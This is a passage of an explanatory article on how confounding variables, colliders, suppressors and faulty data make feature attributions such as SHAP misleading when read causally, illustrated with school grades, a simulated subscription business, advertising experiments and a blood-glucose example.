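# How confounding variables and poor data mislead the interpretation of model predictions

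## What a feature attribution reports

A predictive model is a rule that uses recorded facts about a case, called features (a patient's age and blood pressure, say), to guess another fact, called the label. A computer finds the rule by adjusting it until its guesses come close to the recorded labels of past cases. Banks use such models to predict which borrowers will default, and hospitals use them to predict which patients will get worse. Many of the most accurate models are too complicated for anyone to read, so researchers have built tools that explain their predictions from the outside. One of the most common is feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define the task narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature, and distinguish it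 from the wider aim of making models understandable.

A feature attribution describes a model, but people often read its scores as findings about the world. If blood pressure gets a high score, they may conclude that it affects the patient's health. Sometimes it does, but the model is trained on records that can mix causes together, omit some, or contain errors. An attribution can therefore describe the model perfectly and still mislead readers about patients.

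Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, have a small example that will do for most of what follows. An imaginary researcher, Laura, uses real records from Portuguese schools to study how skill in language and skill in mathematics go together. Her first model has one feature, a student's grade in Portuguese, and one label, the grade in maths, both out of 20. The best-fitting line is

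predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

where 12.55 is the average grade in Portuguese. For a student with 15 in Portuguese the line predicts 12.35 in maths, which is 1.89 above the average prediction. There is only one feature, so its attribution is the whole 1.89. Laura then replaces the line with a neural network that uses all the features in the dataset. The mean squared error on unseen students drops from 16.0 to 8.9, or roughly from four marks to three. The price is that the network contains no 0.77. Its weights don't correspond to anything about students one by one, and Laura needs an attribution method to get a number for Portuguese at all.

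A feature attribution comes at the end of a chain that runs from the world to recorded data, then to a model, then to an explanation. Students learn and sit tests, a school records part of that, a fitting procedure turns the records into a model, and an attribution method turns the model into scores. *From Correlation to Causation* (2022) treats interpretation as reasoning back along this chain, from the explanation to the model, then to the dataset, then to the population behind it. Each step back needs its own justification, and most explanation tools only help with the first. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues complain that the usual methods clarify individual predictions but overlook people's earlier decisions about the data and the set-up of the analysis.

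### Three questions

Suppose a teacher receives Laura's result that Portuguese contributed +1.89 to this student's predicted grade. She might want to learn three different things from it.

A feature attribution can report which features the model uses. The model uses the Portuguese grade, for example, if changing that grade and leaving the other inputs alone can change the output. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) calls this functional relevance, and defines a feature as irrelevant if the output never depends on it, whatever values the other features take. This definition depends only on the model, not on the data. An explanation of what the model uses is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, whether or not the model is right about the world.

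*What goes with the outcome in the data?* A student's Portuguese grade goes with the maths grade if knowing it helps predict the maths grade, either on its own or in addition to everything else in the records. Raskutti and colleagues treat the loss of accuracy from leaving a feature out as a separate notion, predictive relevance. But with a flexible enough model and a suitable measure of error, the features that are irrelevant in this sense are the same ones that add no information to the rest of the records.

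*Which features would change the outcome if someone altered them?* If the school added extra Portuguese lessons and Portuguese grades rose by a mark, would maths grades rise too?

The first two questions can have different answers even when causation isn't involved. Raskutti and colleagues describe a dataset that contains the same column twice, and a model that adds half of one copy to half of the other. The model uses both columns, since changing either one in the input changes the output, but neither adds information once the other is available. A second model could put all its weight on the first copy and predict equally well, and a faithful explanation of that model would give the second copy zero attribution.

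Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the question that matters depends on who is asking. Someone refused a loan needs to know about the bank's model, including its quirks. A biologist looking for the genes that affect the response to a cancer drug has little interest in the model she trained, because a quite different one might have fitted the same data. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about a phenomenon, and say that the two goals "must not be conflated". They also note that their own method for learning about a phenomenon reveals only associations unless the researcher makes further assumptions.

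The loan applicant's question about what she should change is easy to misread because it sounds causal. Closing two bank accounts might well improve her score, and a faithful attribution can help her find that out, but that doesn't mean closing them would make her more likely to repay. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses separate symbols for a person's true features and the numbers typed into the algorithm. The typed numbers cause the output, because the software computes it from them, but the output is "not a property of the external world". So an attribution can be causal about the software and carry no causal information about borrowers. The same confusion arises in medicine. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) says that explaining an outcome model answers the prognostic question of which characteristics drive the predicted risk. Finding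 which characteristics distort an estimate of a treatment's effect is a separate task.

### The Shapley value

Most of the attributions in later sections are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who had won them together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied them to individual predictions under the name SHAP, which is now a widely used family of methods and software. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

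The difficulty is that a feature's contribution depends on which other features are already in play. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* uses a model of apartment prices, with a nearby park, the floor area, the storey and a ban on cats as features. To find what the ban contributes, take each of the eight possible sets of the other three features, from the empty set to all three. For each set, compute the predicted price with the ban and without it, and take the difference. The Shapley value is a weighted average of the eight differences. In general, for a model with M features,

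φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The weight looks worse than it is. Line up all the features in random order, and the weight is the chance that the features ahead of i are exactly those in S. The Shapley value is therefore the average jump in the prediction when feature i arrives.

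Computing a Shapley value requires filling in the features outside S. The simplest method treats the features as independent and averages the model's output over the values that the absent features take in the data. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes how other methods lead to different versions of the Shapley value.

With that choice, and a linear model f(x) = b + β₁x₁ + … + βₘxₘ, the whole formula collapses. Write μⱼ for the mean of feature j. Then v(S) is b, plus βₖxₖ for each feature in S, plus βₖμₖ for each feature outside it. Moving feature j into the set replaces βⱼμⱼ with βⱼxⱼ and touches nothing else, so the jump is βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) for every S. The weights add up to one. Hence

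φ(j) = βⱼ (xⱼ − μⱼ)

or coefficient times (value minus mean). *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves it in the same way. Laura's student gets 0.77 × (15 − 12.55) = 1.89, as before. Add up the scores of all the features and the total is the prediction minus the average prediction. (Lundberg and Lee print b as the starting value, which is only right when every feature has mean zero.)

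The actual outcome does not appear in this formula. It influenced the choice of β during fitting, but the calculation after that concerns only the model. A Shapley value can therefore be exact even when the model is badly wrong about the world.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Answering the third question requires a way to represent causes, usually a graph in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. Causal researchers write this as do(X = x) to distinguish it from observing that X equals x. Raskutti and colleagues use interventions to define causal relevance. They call X causally irrelevant to Y if the distribution of Y stays the same whatever value X is set to.

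Several graphs could lie behind Laura's 0.77. One is

Portuguese ← diligence → maths

in which hard-working students do well in both subjects and neither grade affects the other. Diligence is then a confounder, a common cause of the feature and the outcome, which makes them vary together. It has to affect both. *ConfoundingSHAP* gives the near miss of a variable that strongly predicts who receives a treatment but has no direct effect on the outcome, which does not make it a confounder.

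Another possibility is

Portuguese → reading of word problems → maths

where language skill does help with maths, by way of understanding the questions. The middle variable is a mediator. Mediators cause the opposite mistake, because a model that has the mediator may have no use for the original cause. Raskutti and colleagues strip this to its bones with X → M → Y, where M copies X and Y copies M. Anyone who knows M gains nothing from X, although changing X changes Y. Put a little noise between X and M, and a linear model trained on both gives M all the weight and X none. X then has an attribution of zero for every case, and it is still the thing to change.

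The arrows can also run into a shared effect:

Portuguese → scholarship ← maths

Suppose that half the students are strong in maths, half are strong in Portuguese, the two strengths are independent, and anyone strong in at least one subject gets a scholarship. Among scholarship holders, everyone weak in Portuguese is strong in maths, since they needed one strength to qualify, but only half of those strong in Portuguese are also strong in maths. A model trained only on scholarship holders would therefore find that strength in Portuguese predicts weaker maths. The scholarship is a collider, a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed makes its causes correlated. A dataset that covers only scholarship holders holds it fixed, possibly without anyone noticing.

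A predictive model can use an association whichever of these graphs is true. *Feature salience* (2026) compares a genetic mutation that raises the risk of a disease, a body part that the disease has altered, and a feature that shares a common cause with the disease. A model can exploit all of these associations "in equal measure".

### An exact attribution for a feature with no effect

As a numerical example of the diligence graph, let Z be a student's diligence and e a gift for languages that doesn't affect maths. Z and e are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The student's Portuguese score is X = Z + e and their maths score is Y = 2Z, both measured from the average. Nobody has recorded Z or e, so the model's only input is X.

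The least-squares slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance of Z + e with 2Z is 2 and the variance of Z + e is also 2, so the slope is 1 and the model is f(x) = x. The linear formula gives X an attribution of 1 × (x − 0) = x, so a student with X = 2 has a predicted Y of 2 and an attribution of 2.

This answers the first question exactly, since moving the input by one moves the output by one everywhere. It also answers the second question well, because students who are one apart in X are, on average, one apart in Y. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that the best possible prediction under squared error is the average outcome for people with the given features, and here that average is exactly x. More students or a larger network would therefore give the same line. Individual predictions can still be wrong. The model predicts 2 for every student with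 X = 2, but a student with Z = 2 and e = 0 has a Y of 4, and one with Z = 0 and e = 2 has a Y of 0. These errors average out and would not arouse suspicion.

Now a teacher intervenes. She coaches a student in Portuguese until X goes from 2 to 5. The model's output goes to 5. The student's maths grade stays where it was, because Y = 2Z and the coaching did nothing to Z. Janzing and colleagues trace the gap between observing and setting to the distribution used for the averaging. In this example both calculations average the same quantity, 2Z, over different people:

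observing X = x: the average of 2Z over students who have X = x, which is x

setting X = x: the average of 2Z over all students, which is 0

Students who already have a high X are mostly diligent ones. Students whom a teacher pushes to a high X are just students.

The explanation describes the model correctly, and the model correctly captures the relation between X and Y in the records. The error enters at the first link in the chain, from the world to the recorded data, because the records omit Z. It leads to a false belief when a reader draws conclusions about the world from the attribution as if nothing were missing. If Z is added to the records, the same kind of model, trained on X and Z for the same students, learns a coefficient of 0 for X and 2 for Z. The same attribution method then gives X zero for every student, though some of the false attribution to X returns if the records measure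 Z badly.

Without Z, explaining the model more carefully would not show whether coaching works. In a second school, Portuguese could really drive maths, with Y = X + u, where u is independent noise with variance 2. The variance of Y is 4 and its covariance with X is 2, just as in the first school. If the variables are normally distributed, the two datasets are statistically identical. They lead to the same model and the same attribution of 2 for a student with X = 2, yet coaching works in the second school and is useless in the first. Only an assumption about how the data arose can distinguish the two schools. Sarpong and Commey write that attributions become causal only under such assumptions, which authors rarely state and which hold even more rarely.

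An experiment could replace the assumption. If a lottery decided who was coached to which level of X, diligence would no longer be correlated with X, and the slope in the first school would be zero. Raskutti and colleagues prove more generally that, under randomisation, a feature has no association with the outcome if and only if it has no effect on it. This also requires that the recorded outcome is the one the assigned value produced, and that every value of interest had a chance of being assigned.

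### Faults in the data

The first link can also fail for reasons other than an unrecorded cause. "Data quality" is a broad term, so it helps to consider only the faults that change what a model learns and therefore what its attributions show.

Some recorded values are wrong. Suppose clerks made random errors in copying Laura's Portuguese grades, and the errors added as much variance as the true grades had. The slope would fall by half, from 0.77 to about 0.39, and the attribution for a recorded 15 would fall from 1.89 to 0.94. The relation between the subjects would be as strong as before, but the model would have correctly learned that *recorded* Portuguese grades are a poor guide.

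Other values are missing, and most software needs a value in every cell. Filling the gaps with estimates is called imputation, and the crudest estimate is the average. A student who was ill on the day of the Portuguese exam then gets the average score, 12.55. Her value minus the mean is zero, so her attribution for Portuguese is zero whatever the slope. This describes the prediction correctly, but a reader could easily take it to mean that her Portuguese is unremarkable. Whole students can be missing as well. If the school only kept files on those who did well in at least one subject, the scholarship problem arises again.

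Labels can mislead because they are wrong, as when someone enters a fail for a pass, or because they correctly record the wrong quantity. Laura wants to know about mathematical skill but has grades, so the grade is a proxy label. If teachers unconsciously added 0.2 of a mark in maths for every mark a student had in Portuguese, then 0.2 of her 0.77 would reflect the teachers' marking rather than the students' skill. A more accurate model wouldn't fix this, because it would only predict the grades better.

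Records also change after collection, as analysts merge files, convert units, drop odd cases and rescale columns, usually for good reasons. If an analyst converts one school's grades with the wrong factor, that school ends up with its own range of values, and a model can use the Portuguese grade to identify which school a student attends. If that school also has an unusually good maths department, the attribution will credit the Portuguese grade with the department's effect.

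The last fault is unknown origin, where nobody knows which schools or years the rows came from, or what was done to them before they reached the file. Every number in such a file might be right. Paterakis and colleagues want explanations to come with the data's provenance, meaning a record of where the data came from. Without knowing which school supplied the rows, nobody can go back to that school's own files to find a wrong conversion factor.

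## Subscription renewals: a hidden cause reverses the sign

In the diligence example, the model had one input and one missing cause. Company records usually have many overlapping columns, so one model can mislead about several features for different reasons and still be right about others. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, shows this happening in a simulated company that sells subscriptions and wants to know which customers will renew. The researchers wrote the program that generates the customers, so they know the true effect of every feature.

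The program generates 10,000 customers, and the model receives eight facts about each one: the discount offered at renewal, the money spent on advertising to that customer, monthly usage, the time since the last product upgrade, the number of bugs the customer reported, the number of sales calls, the number of interactions of any kind, and the health of the regional economy. Two more variables affect renewal but never reach the model. One is how much the customer needs the product, and the other is how many bugs the customer actually ran into. The causal graph has these arrows:

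- sales calls → product need, interactions, renewal
- product need → discount, monthly usage, bugs reported, renewal
- monthly usage → bugs faced, ad spend, renewal
- bugs faced → bugs reported, renewal
- last upgrade → ad spend, renewal
- interactions, discount, economy → renewal

The program turns these into a chance of renewal through the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of renewing divided by the chance of not renewing. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With the code's constants multiplied out, the equation is

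log-odds = 1.26 × need + 0.56 × usage + 0.70 × economy + 0.35 × discount + 0.035 × sales calls + 0.105 × interactions − 0.0175 × bugs faced + 0.70 / (0.25 + t/4) + 0 × ad spend − 2.8 + noise

where t is the time since the last upgrade, on a scale from 0 to 20. Need dwarfs everything the company could do about discounts. One standard deviation more need multiplies a customer's odds of renewing by about 3.5, while the largest possible discount, 50%, multiplies them by about 1.2. Ad spend has a coefficient of zero, and reported bugs don't appear in the equation at all.

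The researchers trained a model with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it, and computed SHAP values for the model's predictions. To find a feature's true effect, they reran the program that generated the data with that feature set to the same value for every customer, recorded the average renewal rate, and repeated this for other values. This procedure carries out the intervention do(X = x) directly, which is possible only because the customers are simulated.

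### SHAP values against true effects

The discount, ad spend and reported bugs had the largest SHAP values overall. A manager deciding what to change would start with these three and be wrong about each.

At any given level of need, a bigger discount makes renewal slightly more likely, yet the SHAP values for the discount fall as the discount rises. This is because the sales staff in the simulation give bigger discounts to people who seem uninterested. The program's formula gives a customer with a need of −1 an average discount of about 31%, and a customer with a need of +1 about 19%. The extra 12 points of discount add 0.04 to the first customer's log-odds of renewal, but the lower need subtracts 2.52, about sixty times as much. Big discounts therefore go with cancellations in the records.

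For reported bugs, the SHAP plot misleads in the other direction. SHAP values rise with the number of reports, but reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running into one makes renewal slightly less likely. Customers who need the product more use it more, so they run into more bugs, and they also report a larger share of them. For example, if two customers each run into three bugs, the customer with a need of −1 reports one bug and the customer with a need of +1 reports two. Someone who read the SHAP plot causally would conclude that shipping more bugs increases renewals.

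Nobody would act on that result, but the one for ad spend is more dangerous because it is plausible. SHAP values rise with ad spend, which is the effect companies hope for when they advertise, but advertising does nothing in the simulation. Both confounders, monthly usage and time since the last upgrade, are in the data. Recording the confounder reduced the false attribution to zero in the diligence example, but it isn't enough here because of how the company sets its ad budget. Ad spend is roughly 0.95 times monthly usage, plus 1 if the last upgrade was under two time units ago, plus another 1 if it was under one. An ad spend of 2.5 therefore identifies a customer with middling usage and a very recent upgrade, both of which predict renewal.

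XGBoost uses regularisation, which favours simpler models when they predict about as well as complicated ones. Ad spend combines information about usage and upgrades, so the fitted trees can stay simpler by splitting on it in place of some splits on those two causes. SHAP then correctly shows that the model uses ad spend. Dillon and colleagues call this observed confounding, in contrast to the hidden confounding that affects discounts and bug reports, because the data needed to correct it already exist.

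SHAP understates the effect of sales calls. Each call counts as an interaction, and interactions help renewal. The sales call and interaction columns hold the same number for about 82% of customers, since the program adds a few other contacts only at random. Features that carry the same information about the outcome are called redundant. As with the duplicated column in the previous section, the model can split the credit between them in many ways, and here most of it went to interactions. A second model trained on sales calls alone produced SHAP values much closer to the true effect.

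The model does get the economy's effect right. Its SHAP values rise with the health of the economy, and so does the true renewal rate. The program draws the economy at random, independently of every other column and both hidden variables, so the economy can't be a proxy for any of them. An attribution can match a causal effect under those conditions, which are rare outside experiments.

The recorded data can reveal only some of the confounding. The SHAP software includes a redundancy measure that, by default, trains a small XGBoost model on each pair of features and scores the pair from 0 (perfectly redundant) to roughly 1 (independent). It then groups similar features into a tree. The economy correctly joins the other features only at the very top, and ad spend sits close to usage and upgrades. Discounts and reported bugs also look fairly independent of the other features, but they are confounded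 by need, which has no column. No calculation on the recorded data could have put need in the tree, so someone who knows how the sales staff behave has to identify it.

### The same model as a forecast

The model can still forecast how many customers will renew, which a finance department needs to know to estimate next year's revenue. Customers with large discounts do renew less often. The data don't record how much each customer needs the product, so the discount is one of the best clues to that need. Removing it from the model because its sign looked wrong would probably make the forecast worse.

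The forecast depends on people continuing to behave as they did in the training data. If the company concludes from the SHAP plot that discounts put customers off and abolishes them, the discount column will no longer carry any information about customers' need for the product. The model would then predict higher renewal rates for the reluctant customers who used to get large discounts, even though they need the product as little as before. Dillon and colleagues therefore judge a forecasting model by its accuracy on unseen customers from the same kind of population, and don't count a surprising direction in the plot against it. The mistake begins when a second team uses the model to decide what to change.

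### Regressing leftovers on leftovers

For ad spend, that second team can do better with the data it has. Double machine learning, which *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) set out, estimates the effect of one chosen feature while allowing for many recorded confounders. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the chosen feature, here ad spend, from the possible confounders. Subtract the prediction from each customer's actual ad spend and keep the leftover.
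2. Train a model to predict the outcome, here renewal, from the same confounders. Keep the leftover again.
3. Regress the second leftover on the first. The slope is the estimated effect.

If advertising works, customers who got more of it than expected from their usage and upgrades should also renew more than expected from those two factors.

In the diligence example, the Portuguese score was X = Z + e and the maths score was Y = 2Z, where Z is diligence and e is a gift for languages. If the school has recorded Z, the best prediction of X from Z is Z, which leaves e, and the best prediction of Y is 2Z, which leaves 0. The slope of 0 on e is 0, which is the true effect. If the school hasn't recorded Z, it has nothing to predict from, so the leftovers are X and Y themselves and the slope is 1, as before.

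With straight-line models this procedure gives the same answer as an ordinary regression with the confounders included, a result known as the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. The extra machinery matters when the confounders act in complicated ways. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, write the model as

Y = θD + g(X) + ε

where D is the chosen feature, θ its effect, X now stands for the recorded confounders, and g can be any function. A tempting shortcut is to estimate g with a flexible model, subtract it from Y and regress the result on D. Any error in g then mixes with D, which is itself related to X, and biases θ directly. Flexible models always make such errors, since regularisation trades some bias for stability. Using the leftover of D in place of D removes most of the problem, because that leftover averages zero at every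 value of X. Only products of two errors remain. If both predictions are off by a tenth, the damage to θ is of the order of a hundredth.

Flexible models also partly memorise the rows they train on, which makes the leftovers for those rows too small. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the customers into groups and computing the leftovers for each group with models trained on the other groups.

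Dillon and colleagues applied double machine learning to ad spend, with the other seven features as controls, and got a p-value of 0.85. If advertising had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 85% of the time. The generating equation confirms that the true effect is zero, but the p-value alone is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Usage and upgrades almost determine ad spend, and the only independent part is a random multiplier on usage, between 0.90 and 0.99. Even if the first step predicted ad spend from the controls perfectly, it would leave at most 0.045 unexplained in either direction, on a feature that runs from 0 to nearly 3. A test that relies on so little variation could easily miss a modest effect, so a real company, which has no generating equation to check, would have to look at the width of the confidence interval.

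The choice of prediction model can matter too. Ahrens and colleagues re-examined data on an online marketplace for small jobs to estimate how much faster a job fills when it pays more. The confounders included the text of the job description. Equally reasonable learning programs gave estimates far enough apart to change the conclusion.

### What to control for

The team also has to decide which features to control for. Predictive importance is a poor guide, since a good predictor such as the economy may not be a confounder. *ConfoundingSHAP* addresses this by using Shapley values to split the bias in an estimated treatment effect among the features that cause it, instead of splitting a prediction. In the simulation, the redundancy tree already points to the two confounders, usage and upgrades.

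Other overlapping features should not be controlled for. Interactions are a mediator for sales calls, since calls cause interactions and interactions help renewal. By the generating equation, one more call adds 0.035 to the log-odds of renewal directly, 0.105 through the extra interaction, and 0.126 by raising product need by 0.1. The total is about 0.27, ignoring some very small indirect effects. Holding interactions fixed removes the 0.105, so the estimate drops to about 0.16. That is the correct effect for a call that somehow didn't count as an interaction, but a manager deciding whether to make more calls needs the total effect of 0.27.

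Different features need different controls, so each causal question needs its own analysis rather than one model for all of them. Suppose the company could measure need perfectly and added it to the data. The estimate for discounts would improve, because need confounds discounts. But need also mediates the effect of sales calls. With both need and interactions held fixed, a call would appear to have only its direct effect of 0.035, about an eighth of its total effect.

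Dillon and colleagues recommend controlling for a doubtful feature when the causal graph is unknown. They consider this safer because an unnecessary control tends to hide a real effect, while leaving out a necessary one tends to produce a false effect. This is reasonable for mediators but fails for colliders. In the scholarship example from the previous section, holding the scholarship fixed created a link between two independent skills.

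### When the confounder has no column

The researchers then used double machine learning to estimate the discount's effect, again with the other seven features as controls. The estimate was large and negative, but the true effect is small and positive. A method designed for causal questions therefore got the sign wrong, just as the SHAP plot had.

Usage and bug reports reveal only part of a customer's need. The rest still affects both leftovers: low need brings a large discount and makes renewal unlikely. The third step therefore finds that the two leftovers move in opposite directions and outputs that slope as the discount's effect. About two thirds of the variation in this company's discounts is pure chance, and an analyst who could isolate that part could use it as an experiment. But the program records only the final discount, and separating out the random part would require knowing each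 customer's need.

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested how far rich data can make up for this in practice. It used 663 advertising experiments on Facebook, with a median of about 7.3 million users each. Every experiment had a random control group that could not see the ads, which gives a trustworthy estimate of the ads' effect. The researchers then set the control groups aside and, among the people eligible to see the ads, compared those who saw them with those who didn't. They adjusted for differences between the two groups by double machine learning, with over 5,000 features per user, including Facebook's own estimates of how likely each person was to respond.

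They measured lift, the extra responses due to the ads as a percentage of the responses that the same people would have made anyway.

| Response | Median lift, experiments | Median lift, double machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% |
| Late steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% |

An advertiser relying on the adjusted figures would have believed that ads raised purchases by nearly five times as much as they did. An older method, which compares users with similar estimated chances of seeing the ad, did even worse, with a median of 64% for the late steps. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook runs a new auction each time an ad space comes up to decide who sees an ad, and platforms do not usually store the details of each auction. Double machine learning worked for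 ad spend in the simulation because the file included every confounder, whereas Facebook's 5,000 columns lacked the important ones.

The assumption that the data include every confounder is called unconfoundedness, and analysts cannot test it using the recorded data alone. Ahrens and colleagues warn that no estimation method replaces the reasoning behind this assumption. A company could try to record customers' need for the product, for instance by asking them, but noisy answers would remove only part of the bias.

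### Randomisation and nudges

The most reliable solution is to set discounts by lottery, as with the coaching in the previous section, and compare renewal rates, but that may take a lot of customers. In the generating equation, ten extra points of discount raise the renewal rate by less than one percentage point. If the company split its 10,000 customers into two equal groups, chance alone would typically move the difference between their renewal rates by about one point. A trial of that size would show that the large negative effect is false, but it would probably be too small to show that the true effect is positive.

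Sometimes a company can't dictate the discount but can influence it. Suppose it emails a coupon to a random half of its customers, and they end up with discounts five points larger on average than the rest. If their renewal rate is 0.3 points higher, each point of discount is worth 0.3 / 5 = 0.06 points of renewal. The email is an instrumental variable, or instrument. It has to meet three conditions:

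- *Relevance.* The email must actually change the discounts.
- *Exogeneity.* It must be unrelated to the hidden confounder. Choosing the recipients at random takes care of this.
- *Exclusion.* It must affect renewal only through the discount. If the email also reminds people that they have a subscription they'd forgotten about, the calculation credits the reminder to the discount.

Dillon and colleagues mention two other sources of partial randomness. If a company introduces a policy in some regions before others, analysts can compare how renewals change in each. If only customers above a revenue threshold qualify for an offer, analysts can compare customers just above it with those just below.

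An instrument normally yields one number for one feature. Sun, Xia and Liu (2024), in *Data-faithful Feature Attribution*, use instruments to produce Shapley values for all the features together. Their toy example concerns income. Ability A is uniform between 0 and 1, education E is ability plus an independent uniform number, working time W is uniform between 0 and 1, and income is E × W + A. Take a person with E = 1.5 and W = 1. The Shapley value for education averages two jumps:

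- with working time unknown, the product E × W goes from an average of 0.5 to 0.75, a jump of 0.25
- with working time known to be 1, it goes from an average of 1 to 1.5, a jump of 0.5

Education therefore contributes 0.375. But people with E = 1.5 also have an average ability of 0.75, against 0.5 in the population. A model trained on education and working time adds that 0.25 to both jumps, and education gets 0.625. Two fifths of its score is really ability. (The paper prints 0.875 and 0.625 for the two values because one entry in its table should be 1 and not 0.5. The excess of 0.25 is right.)

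Their remedy changes the model but not the attribution method. The researchers first train a model to predict education from the instrument and the other features. It gives a range of likely values for each person, which varies with the instrument but not with the person's ability. They then train a second model so that its predicted income, averaged over that range, is as close as possible to the person's actual income. The education values used in training no longer vary with ability, so training no longer leads the second model to attribute ability's effect to education. Applying SHAP to this second model gives the method its name, IV-SHAP. It explains what determines income if the assumptions hold, but it does not explain the predictive model that a bank or employer might already be using.

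On simulated data with a known answer, IV-SHAP was usually much closer to the truth than ordinary SHAP when both used neural networks. With XGBoost and only a weak hidden confounder, ordinary SHAP did better. Predicting a feature from an instrument introduces errors that can be larger than the confounding error the method removes.

Sun and colleagues also used real records of 758 people in the American labour market. The outcome was the logarithm of weekly earnings, and the instrument for a person's education was the mother's years of education. The records include an IQ score and a test of knowledge about the world of work. The researchers hid both scores from the methods they were testing. For the benchmark, they trained a separate model that included the scores. They then measured how much of a person's earnings each method attributed to between one and five years of schooling. Ordinary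 SHAP missed the benchmark by 55% to 57%, and IV-SHAP by 15% to 18%.

That is a large improvement, but the benchmark is only an estimate of the true effect. Test scores measure ability imperfectly, and schooling may itself raise them, in which case including them hides part of schooling's effect, just as including interactions hid part of the effect of sales calls. The error measure also compares averages over everyone, so a method could score well and still be wrong about individuals. The instrument, mothers' education, is also doubtful. Its correlation of 0.34 with children's education satisfies relevance, but its correlation of 0.23 with children's IQ suggests that exogeneity fails. The researchers concede that the instrument is "not perfectly ideal".

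Their theory also assumes that the hidden confounder adds to the outcome. In the renewal simulation, need acts on the log-odds instead, so the same increase in need changes the chance of renewal a great deal for a wavering customer and hardly at all for a committed one.

A second real dataset, from the American census, has a more credible instrument, a person's quarter of birth. Children born early in the year started school older, so those who left as soon as the law allowed, at 16, had less schooling. Few parents plan births with this in mind, so the quarter should have little to do with ability. But it also has little effect on schooling. Among people born in the 1920s, average schooling rose from 11.39 years for those born in the first quarter to 11.57 for those born in the last. Ordinary SHAP attributed 2.18% of log earnings to an extra year of education, and IV-SHAP attributed 2.06%.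 The researchers expected a drop, but the census has no measure of ability to check it against.

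## Blood glucose and breakfast: credit for a feature unrelated to the outcome

In the subscription example, the misleading scores belonged to features that did vary with renewal in the records. A feature can also get a large score when it has no relation to the outcome, even if the records are complete and correct. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a small example. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to find out whether the patient has diabetes. The patient should have arrived without eating but had breakfast anyway. The reading is

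G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, in grams, and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise. U is random noise, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. In this simulated population 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfasts average 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25, and they are the same for people with and without the disease.

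### The best possible predictor

Suppose a model receives G and C and has unlimited data to learn from. The best it can do is to subtract everything in the reading that has nothing to do with diabetes:

r = G − 85 − 0.4C

This leaves 40Y + U. In healthy patients r is spread around 0, and in diabetic patients around 40, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. Before the test, the log-odds of diabetes are ln(0.15/0.85) = −1.735. By Bayes' rule, the test adds the logarithm of the ratio between the two normal densities at r, which is [r² − (r − 40)²]/200 = 0.4r − 8. The total is

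log-odds = −9.735 + 0.4(G − 85 − 0.4C)

Multiplied out, each unit of glucose adds 0.4 to the log-odds and each gram of carbohydrate subtracts 0.16.

Suppose two patients both have a reading of 135. The first ate 60 grams of carbohydrate, so r is 26 and the predicted risk is about 66%. The second ate 100 grams, so r is 10 and the predicted risk is about 0.3%. The second patient's risk is low because a healthy person who has eaten 100 grams has an expected reading of 125, and noise can easily account for the other 10 units.

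The negative weight on breakfast is therefore correct, and it makes the model better. If we pick one diabetic and one healthy patient at random, ranking them by glucose alone puts the healthy one at higher risk 2.3% of the time. With the full formula, this happens 0.2% of the time. But breakfast alone doesn't predict diabetes, since the risk is 15% both for people who ate 20 grams and for people who ate 100.

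### How this differs from confounding

The causal graph is

breakfast → glucose reading ← diabetes

so the reading is a collider. Across all patients, the diabetic and healthy groups both average 60 grams. Among patients with a reading of exactly 135, the healthy ones ate 92.5 grams on average and the diabetic ones 42.5. This is the scholarship example again, except that nobody has left any records out. The model holds the reading fixed simply by having it as an input.

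A suppressor is a feature that helps prediction by removing noise from another feature, and it can itself be unrelated to the outcome. Martin and Haufe point out that the literature has several conflicting definitions. They use a broader one, in which a suppressor is any feature connected to the outcome by a path that contains a collider. Such a feature may also carry its own information about the outcome.

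Breakfast and diabetes have no link in the raw records, but adding the glucose column creates one. This differs from the confounding in the discount example, where a column for product need would have removed the false part of a link already present in the raw records. More data doesn't remove the link between breakfast and diabetes, because it is real among patients with the same glucose reading. Martin and Haufe trained their models on three million simulated patients, and high-carbohydrate breakfasts still got negative Shapley values.

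For the two patients above, the Shapley values come straight from the formula. Someone who knows only the reading of 135 should put the risk at 37%, and someone who knows only the breakfast should put it at 15%. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can arrive gives the following scores, in percentage points of risk:

- The patient who ate 60 grams gets +36.5 for glucose and +14.6 for breakfast.
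- The patient who ate 100 grams gets +3.6 for glucose and −18.3 for breakfast.

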